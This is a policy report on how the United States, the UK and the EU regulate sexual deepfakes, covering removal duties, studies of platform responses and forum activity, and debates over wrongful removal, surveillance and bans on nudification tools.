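Governments have tried three approaches to sexual deepfakes, which take effect at different times. A ban on nudification tools can prevent people from making the images. Criminal penalties apply after someone has made or shared an image, though the threat of punishment may deter some people. A removal duty applies once someone has found and reported a posted image. Removal can limit how many more people see the image, but it doesn't delete copies people have already saved.

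### The rules in December 2026

In the United States, the criminal penalties in the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect when President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Platforms had another year to prepare for the Act's removal rules, which are enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Since 19 May 2026, according to the FTC (2026), platforms have had to let people request the removal of intimate images posted without their consent. They must take down the images, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per offence, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*.

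Sharing or threatening to share a fake intimate image has been an offence in England and Wales since January 2024. Making one became an offence two years later. Platforms also have duties under the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces throughout the United Kingdom. They must assess the risk that users will come across illegal content, and remove such content swiftly once they know about it.

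Criminal law on sexual deepfakes still differs between European Union countries. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to create a sexual deepfake and then share it publicly, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive does not require them to criminalise making a deepfake and keeping it private. The Digital Services Act already requires companies that host users' content to provide a way to report illegal material and to explain why they remove content.

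The table shows which acts these laws cover when the person depicted is an adult.

| Act | United States (federal law) | England and Wales | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Not covered | Offence since February 2026 | Covered only if public sharing follows |
| Sharing | Up to two years in prison | Offence | Minimum offence due by June 2027 |
| Threatening | Up to 18 months in prison | Offence | Minimum offence due by June 2027, for threats meant to coerce |
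| Viewing | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Failing to remove | Civil penalties if the image stays up after 48 hours | Ofcom can fine the platform | Regulators can fine the platform |

### Reporting an image before the removal duty

Before 2026, American platforms mostly decided for themselves how to handle reports of intimate images. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how X responded to such reports. The researchers generated nude pictures of five fictional women, and used facial recognition and image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts. They then reported 25 of the 50 posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity, and the other 25 as copyright violations under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that requires platforms to remove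 infringing material promptly.

X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the other 25 in three weeks and took no action against those accounts, although its rules called for permanently suspending the original posters of such images.

The same five pictures appeared in both groups, so their content can't explain the difference. But the copyright complaints included a longer legal statement, and the nudity form asked for official identification, which may have counted against reports from invented women. Each post also had only about eight views, and X may have prioritized images with more views. Even so, the contrast is so complete that the legal duty behind the copyright complaints is the most likely explanation.

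Copyright is a poor substitute for a law on intimate images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Law of One's Own* that the DMCA was written for copyright holders. The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so a woman may be able to complain about an altered selfie but not about an altered picture that a friend took. X also passes the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the image, who may be the person she fears. In a preliminary test, reporting one copy of a picture did not lead X to remove another, even when the same account had posted both.

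Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 Americans about reporting intimate images to platforms. The participants' experiences began between 2011 and 2024 and involved image-based sexual abuse in general, so the interviews are more useful for understanding how platforms handle reports than for understanding deepfakes. The researchers looked for people who had at least started a report, and would have missed those who gave up before starting one.

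Participants complained most often that platforms took too long or never answered. One woman's picture stayed on Tumblr for two weeks, and by the time the company acted, people had copied it to other websites. She thought platforms should hide a reported image while they review it. Another participant filled in the same search engine form four to six times because the websites kept re-uploading the pictures after their links disappeared from the results.

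Some participants found that protecting themselves made reporting harder. One young woman repeatedly blocked and unblocked a man who was threatening her, and Reddit then wouldn't let her report him. On Discord, a chat service, she deleted messages she couldn't bear to see and lost the evidence she needed. After she reported someone there, moderators banned her for several days for "teen self-endangerment". She got faster help from a teenage volunteer moderator, who removed the man from their group within hours.

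Three of the 13 could stop reporting within a day. Most of the others needed months or years, and two were still reporting images when the researchers spoke to them. A 48-hour deadline would have helped the woman whose picture stayed on Tumblr for two weeks, if she had found it quickly. It would do less about websites that repost the same pictures.

### What has happened since May 2026

The week before the duty began, the FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of it. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 apps and platforms between 12 and 19 May. All but Apple's app store had some way to report a sexual deepfake by the deadline, but some options were hard to find, and several platforms had no form for people without an account. X already had a form in 2024, and the check couldn't show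 whether any of the forms worked.

On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, objecting that they had no process for requesting the removal of images from their sites. This tackles the tools only indirectly, since a company might add a removal form and go on making fake nudes. If it sends each image only to the customer who ordered it, there may be nothing public to remove. The FTC said the letters were not a formal finding that anyone had broken the law.

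The FTC set up a website for complaints about platforms. In September, its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) encouraged people to use the site if a platform had neither removed an image nor responded after 48 hours. There don't seem to be any published figures yet on how many requests platforms have received, how many they met in time or how many lawful images they removed by mistake. Researchers could learn a good deal by repeating the 2024 test on X, now that a federal law also covers reports of intimate images.

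Search results may remain after an image, or even a whole website, is removed. Agora Digital, the think tank that audited members of parliament, found 47 records still searchable more than a month after authorities had seized a website. Such results may no longer lead to an image, but they can still connect a person's name with pornography. People depicted may therefore need to ask the search engine separately to remove the results. Google's form has an option for images that falsely show someone naked or in a sexual act.

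### Whether the law and a site closure reduced sharing

MrDeepFakes closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The site said an important service provider had permanently cut it off, and nobody has confirmed that the Act was the reason. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton, examines what happened next on three other forums. The first has a section for fakes of well-known people, organised by name, the second is a pornographic image site where users tag their posts, and the third is a board for sexual requests on the anonymous image forum that other researchers have studied.

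Cuevas and Ribeiro used the synthetic control method, which builds a comparison from other parts of the same forum. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because activity on a forum can rise or fall for many reasons. Suppose that in the six months before the vote, weekly posts in the deepfake section closely matched a mixture of 60% of those in one ordinary pornography section and 40% of those in another. If nothing specific to deepfakes then changed, the mixture should continue to match. A gap that opens after the vote estimates the effect.

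To judge whether a gap might be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if the law had targeted it. A rise in deepfakes is more convincing if the deepfake section departed further from its mixture than any other section did, relative to how well each had matched its mixture before. The figures below are averages for the 23 weeks after the vote.

| Section | What they counted each week | Difference from the comparison | Rank among sections tested |
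|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes of well-known people | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Fakes of well-known people | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Image site, "AI-generated" tag | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Image site, "AI-generated" tag | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Image site, "Fakes" tag | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Image site, "Celebrities" tag | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
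| Request board | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

These increases are large compared with the weekly averages over the whole study, which were roughly 1,600 posts in the section on well-known people and 10,300 on the request board. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from the request board and classified 86.1% as requests for sexual deepfakes. Most seemed to concern private people, such as girlfriends, wives, colleagues and classmates.

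Cuevas and Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites. Something similar had happened before, when MrDeepFakes itself opened about a week after Reddit closed r/deepfakes. But the study didn't follow individual users, so it can't show that people moved. MrDeepFakes received about 48,700 posts in seven years, or some 130 a week. Even if it was several times busier by the end, its users could hardly account for all the growth elsewhere.

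Better tools are another possible explanation, because the comparison with ordinary pornography can't correct for something that affects only deepfakes. If new software made deepfakes easier to produce in 2025, the deepfake sections would have outgrown ordinary pornography without any change in the law. The timing gives some reason to suspect a cause other than the vote, since the section on well-known people began to pull ahead in mid-March, six weeks earlier. Cuevas and Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to a British compliance deadline in March.

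The evidence from the other two forums is weaker than the table may suggest. On the image site, the clear increase was under the "AI-generated" tag, which can include pictures of people who don't exist. Posts tagged "Fakes" or "Celebrities", which are more likely to show real people, did not change significantly. The request board ranked first among only ten sections, and one of them would rank first even if nothing had happened. Its forum had also been offline for 11 days just before the vote.

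The study gives good reason to doubt that the law's passage and the loss of the MrDeepFakes site quickly reduced activity on these forums. It can't separate the effects of the two events, and it doesn't show that either caused the increases. It also can't measure the effect of the removal duty, because the data end in September 2025, almost eight months before that duty began.

The removal duty may have little effect on these forums. The forum with a section for well-known people has no procedure for removal requests and seems to be based in Belize. The image site appears to respond to requests. Threads on the anonymous forum disappear within days, often before a complaint could take effect, though users may have saved the images by then. Ofcom has fined that forum, which disputes the regulator's authority over it.

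### Finding and deterring the people responsible

A criminal law can deter people only if they think they might be caught. Medeiros and colleagues found that many users of the forums they studied knew about the laws but weren't worried about them. The researchers also point out that laws against making or sharing images don't cover people who supply models or teach others to use them.

AI can make it harder to identify the person responsible. *Traces of Abuse* compares two imagined cases in which a man publishes a sexual video of his former partner. If he secretly filmed a real encounter, the video may show his flat or his tattoos, and few other people could have recorded it. If he made a deepfake from her public photographs, anyone with an internet connection could have done the same. Searching his phone or computer would give the police more evidence, such as nudification software, the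 original photographs or an account with an image service, but they would first need a reason to suspect him.

This argument rests on invented scenarios, and it applies best when the maker is a stranger to the person depicted. In a school or workplace, someone may have seen the maker show the image to others. Surveys suggest that former partners are often responsible, so the person depicted may already know who did it.

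Identifying the person responsible doesn't guarantee a useful response. According to Umbach and colleagues, people in the ten-country survey who had experienced image-based sexual abuse most commonly responded by confronting that person, and most found this unhelpful. In another survey, cited by Li and colleagues, fewer than 30% of adults who had gone to the police about intimate images found it helpful. One of Li and colleagues' own interviewees contacted the police after someone stole nude pictures from a Snapchat account, and the officer replied that the interviewee had taken the pictures and put them there. An officer might instead not take a deepfake seriously because it is fake.

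### Wrongful removal, surveillance and bans on tools

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, told Indicator that the TAKE IT DOWN Act encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". Platforms risk a large fine if they leave up an unlawful image, but the Act protects them if they remove a lawful one in good faith. They have only 48 hours to decide, so deleting is often the safest choice. Pfefferkorn fears that people will use false reports against trans people, sex workers who publish their own images, and political opponents. President Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online".

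Platforms have reacted this way before. After Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking in 2018, Tumblr removed all nude images, including those that people had chosen to publish. One woman Li and colleagues interviewed had spent years trying to get her picture off the site. The ban finally removed it, but also silenced people who had done nothing wrong.

Supporters of a short deadline can reply that wrongly removing a lawful picture is less serious than leaving a deepfake up, because a platform can restore the picture after a few days but can't recall a deepfake that thousands of people have saved. This is a good argument for acting quickly, but not for omitting an appeal process. American copyright law lets someone who posted material dispute its removal, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act has no equivalent procedure. A platform could hide a reported image at once, review it and restore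 it if the report was false. That would still hurt a sex worker who loses income during the review or a satirist whose cartoon disappears the week before an election, but less than permanent removal would.

The duty to remove copies also raises a concern about surveillance. To find copies, a platform usually calculates a digital fingerprint, called a hash, for the reported image and compares it with the hashes of other files. If it checks every upload, it inspects the files of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. On services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message, the company could check files only by weakening the encryption or scanning them on people's phones.

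One reply to the surveillance objection is that the Act requires platforms to remove only identical copies they know about, which is much narrower than searching every private message for nudity. Matching hashes also doesn't require an employee to look at anyone's pictures, and it can spare the person depicted from reporting the same image repeatedly. However, someone may be able to avoid a match by editing the image. Expanding the duty to cover edited copies or private messages would strengthen the surveillance objection.

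A ban on nudification tools avoids some of these problems because nobody has to find and judge individual images. But it is harder to write, because a general image generator can make both fake nudes and harmless pictures. Minnesota has passed such a ban, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudification tools and Grok's edits of real people, but argues that the law is far too broad and clearly violates the constitutional protection of free speech.

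A narrower ban could cover services that advertise undressing real people. It would affect much less lawful speech but would miss general tools such as Grok and models that people run on their own computers. Companies can also restrict tools without a new law. Medeiros and colleagues cite a large model repository's policy against models of real people as evidence that hosts can make a measurable difference.
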